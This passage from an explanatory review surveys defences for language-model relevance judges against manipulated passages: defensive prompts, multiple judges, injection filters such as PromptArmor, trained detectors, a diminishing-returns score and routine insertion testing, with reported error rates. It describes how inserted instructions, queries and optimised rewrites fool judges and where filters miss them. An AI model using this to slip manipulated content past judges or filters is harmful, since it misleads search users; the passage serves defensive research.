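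In the main version, a fifth prompt combines the grades and shows the model the passage again, so the passage could also mislead it at this stage. With Llama 3 8B, this method ranked search systems slightly more accurately than the UMBRELA prompt (τ of 0.95 against 0.93 on the 2023 data), but took 5.4 times as long. The model still overrated many passages, giving a 2 or a 3 to 41% of the 1,994 that human assessors had labelled 0.

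Farzi and Dietz didn't test manipulated text. Vo and colleagues did, using Farzi and Dietz's criteria, and report that inserted queries and instructions raised false positives under those prompts too, though they give no separate figures.

More detailed instructions can also lower a judge's accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a long prompt raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy on a classification task from 95% to 98% but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from nearly 100% to 82%. Detail seems to help most when it supplies a standard that the model couldn't infer. When Jayarao and colleagues gave Qwen 3 4B a rubric describing a proper refusal, its accuracy on safety questions rose from 84% to 95%, a bigger gain than from reasoning. On maths and coding, the rubric added little, while reasoning added 19 points.

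Tamber and Lin tried a narrower instruction. They told GPT-4o to give a 0 to passages with harmful, irrelevant content and never to give a 3 to a passage with unrelated material. Averaged over all positions and numbers of inserted sentences, the results on the 2019 queries were:

| | Usual prompt | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentence added: graded 3 | 43% | 10% |
| Random sentence added: graded 2 or 3 | 97% | 90% |
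| Hateful sentence added: graded 2 or 3 | 77% | 17% |
| Average distance from human labels on ordinary passages | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The instruction largely worked, since most of the remaining high grades for random sentences are 2s, which are fair for these passages. But the average grading error on ordinary passages grew by 13%, and by 22% on the 2020 queries. Search engines grade far more ordinary passages than manipulated ones, so the instruction could easily add more error than it removes.

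### Several judges at once

A majority vote of three judges that are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but real judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even the two judges that agreed least usually agreed with each other more than the best judge agreed with the human labels. Combining four judges improved accuracy by 2.8 points at most. A manipulation that exploits a shared bias, such as a preference for padding, would probably still fool the majority, and each extra judge costs money.

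### Removing the suspicious text

Before a judge reads a document, a filter can find and delete instructions hidden in it. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a language model as the filter. In the paper's own tests on AI agents, filters using GPT-4.1 or o4-mini missed under 1% of these injections and raised false alarms on under 1% of clean inputs. With the older GPT-3.5, the filter missed 16% and raised false alarms on 11%.

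Vo and colleagues put this kind of filter in front of two relevance judges. These are the false positive rates for text inserted in English:

| Inserted text | GPT-OSS-20B, no filter | GPT-OSS-20B, filter | Qwen3-32B, no filter | Qwen3-32B, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | – | 26% | – |
| Instruction to the judge | 69% | 25% | 54% | 30% |
| The query | 27% | 21% | 38% | 29% |
| A reworded query | – | 23% | – | 32% |
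| Irrelevant text that reads like a normal passage | – | 24% | – | 35% |

The paper doesn't specify whether these results come from the original PromptArmor or from a version the researchers modified to look for queries. It was probably the modified version, because the filtered rates for queries are close to those for unaltered passages, and the paper reports that the original usually fails to recognise an inserted query as an attack while the modified version removes nearly all of them.

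So even the modified filter works poorly on text that resembles ordinary prose. The 35% rate is at least 9 points above Qwen's rate on unaltered passages. But the paper doesn't report the rate for irrelevant text without the filter, so the filter may have removed most of the effect or none of it.

The filter also sometimes deleted or changed legitimate content. That may explain why GPT-OSS rejected up to 8% of relevant passages after filtering in some settings, compared with 3% when the passages were unaltered. Filtering also requires an extra model call for every document.

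Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) found in *Counter-GEO-Bench* that filters designed for harmful content also let pages of fluent misinformation through, because these pages break none of the rules the filters enforce. The researchers' own filter, built to catch such pages, cut their success rate by 47.6%, with almost no loss in answer quality. An attack that had worked half the time would still work about a quarter of the time.

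### Training a detector

A small classifier is much cheaper to run than a second language model. Tamber and Lin trained one on web passages, half of them altered by inserting queries, keywords or random sentences. They then tried it on other subjects:

| Passages | Honest passages flagged | Inserted queries missed | Inserted sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web (TREC 2019) | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
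| Finance forums | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Nutrition and medicine | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| COVID-19 research | 1.4% | 0.2% | 8.9% |

These are good results for a defence that takes so little computation, apart from the sentences it missed in COVID-19 research. But the web collection has 8.8 million passages, so flagging 1.2% of honest ones would remove over 100,000.

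The detector's accuracy also depends on its training examples. A second version was trained on hateful sentences instead of random ones. It missed 26% of the random sentences in the 2019 web passages and flagged 13% of honest finance posts, perhaps because forum users write coarsely. It also became worse at spotting queries inserted in scientific abstracts, missing 12%, although its training on queries was the same.

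A page that someone has rewritten throughout is harder to detect. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEOFlagBench, a collection of 3,200 texts on health, finance, technology and travel. Of these, 2,000 were rewritten using one of eight kinds of generative engine optimisation. The other 1,200 are human-written pages from before October 2022, the same pages with their grammar polished by AI, and unoptimised AI-written articles.

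The detectors' F1 scores combine the share of optimised texts each detector catches with the share of its flagged texts that really are optimised. Flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.77, because most of the test texts were optimised. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, when simply asked to spot optimisation, scored no higher. Both caught 99% of the texts from one method that openly promotes a page, but only 7% and 4%, respectively, of the edits people made by hand.

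Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, reached an F1 of 0.88, close to the best existing method. But its published error rates imply that it flagged about 81% of the honest AI-written articles and only 4% of the honest texts that people originally wrote, so it was largely detecting AI authorship rather than optimisation.

To prevent this shortcut, Chu and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of texts. They counted it as an error if the score rose by less than 2 when someone optimised a page, or if it changed at all when an AI only polished the grammar. For example, if a page scored −1, its optimised version had to score at least 1. This training raised F1 from 0.86 to 0.94.

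They then ran the classifier on 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had returned for real queries, and it flagged 8.9% of them. It flagged 7.0% of the pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% of those last modified in 2026. It flagged none of the 613 Wikipedia pages and 11 of the 54 Amazon pages.

Part of the rise may not be real. The classifier's error rates on the benchmark imply that it still flagged about 12% of honest AI-written articles, compared with 1% of honest human-written texts. If more of the newer pages are AI-written, false alarms alone would raise the figure. Also, only a fifth of the pages had a usable modification date.

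A flagged page isn't necessarily bad, since adding a real statistic also counts as optimisation. Chu and colleagues therefore checked the sources that flagged pages cited, and rated 69% of the citations hard to verify, mostly because they pointed to sites with little editorial control. They didn't do the same for unflagged pages, so it is unclear whether 69% is unusual.

### A score with diminishing returns

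Instead of catching manipulation, a scorer can make it less profitable. Bajemon and Rochet built a score from 11 features that a program can count, such as the density of quotations and statistics. Each feature u runs from 0 to 100, and the score converts it with a square root before weighting:

g(u) = 100 × √(u / 100)

Raising a feature from 25 to 49 moves g from 50 to 70. Raising it from 64 to 100 moves g from 80 to 100, so the same 20-point gain in g requires a 36-point improvement in the feature instead of 24. With the paper's weight for quotations, 0.124, a 20-point gain in g adds about 2.5 points to the content score.

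Taking the square root of a feature provably limits the returns from stuffing it. If an edit raises the feature steadily from zero, making eight times as much of that edit adds at most √8, or about 2.8, times as much to the score. Without the square root, it could add eight times as much. The drawback is that the square root increases the gain from the first step. Going from 0 to 25 adds 50 points instead of 25.

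On 500 pages, one dose of added quotations raised the score by 6.1 points, the largest gain from any of the three features the researchers added. Eight doses of quotations raised it by only 3.5 points, and eight doses of quotations, statistics and references together raised it by 4.5. The cap of about 6 points comes from these measurements, not from the proof, so a writer who used the published formula to tune all 11 features might gain more.

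The score also did no better than chance at separating pages with injected links, scattered keywords or boilerplate from pages with harmless filler. Simply counting repeated words worked better on the links and keywords, and separated heavy keyword stuffing perfectly, but no method tested detected the boilerplate.

Hard to inflate doesn't mean informative. The score's correlation with the order in which AI search engines cited pages was only 0.11. Some of that weakness is unavoidable, because a score that never sees the query must rank two pages the same way every time. If one page deserves to beat the other on a share p of queries, the score's accuracy over all pairs can't exceed:

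ceiling = average of the larger of p and 1 − p

If p is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for three pairs, the upper limit is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3, or 67%. Bajemon and Rochet proved this limit but didn't estimate it for real pages. A more flexible model using the same features did no better than their score, which suggests that better formulas wouldn't help much. The score takes about 70 milliseconds a page and needs no language model, so it could be a quick check on the text alongside a judge that reads the query.

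### Testing the judge routinely

All of these defences can fail without anyone noticing, so they are worth attacking regularly. A team can take passages that people have rejected, insert the query, an invented citation or a stray claim, and compare the grades before and after. Adding neutral filler to a second copy, as Bajemon and Rochet do, shows how much the extra length alone affects the grade. It also helps to test real improvements, such as adding a missing temperature, because otherwise a judge that marks down every altered text would look robust.

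The researchers' own tests exposed two bugs. The feature meant to count quotations recognised definitions but not quoted speech, so adding quotations to French pages lowered the count. The other bug was in the test program that inserted keywords, which put a space between all the letters, so for some time the researchers had been measuring resistance to meaningless single letters.

Such tests are easy to run, but they need many passages to show that a judge is rarely fooled. If none of 30 altered passages fools the judge, the true rate could still be about 10%. If none of 300 does, the rate is probably below 1%. Even then, the result covers only the tricks that someone thought to try.

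### What specialists can add

An insertion test can't reveal that 50 °C is too low for chicken if neither the judge nor the team knows the right figure. Someone who knows the subject has to read the pages, and expert time is expensive, so the choice of pages matters. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 pages and gives 500 of them the top grade of 3, including 50 manipulated ones. A random sample of 200 pages would contain about one of those 50 if drawn from the whole collection, and about 20 if drawn from the top grade.

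The audit should still include some rejected pages, because prompts that tell the judge to be suspicious, filters and detectors all turn away some honest writers. Separate grades for each criterion can speed up the audit by showing whether the judge went wrong on the subject or on the answer. The auditor should grade each page before seeing the model's verdict, because people who see the verdict tend to go along with it.

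Careful readers sometimes disagree too. Even on the narrow question of how accountable a cited source is, Chu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on only 80% of citations (κ = 0.70), and a third settled the rest.
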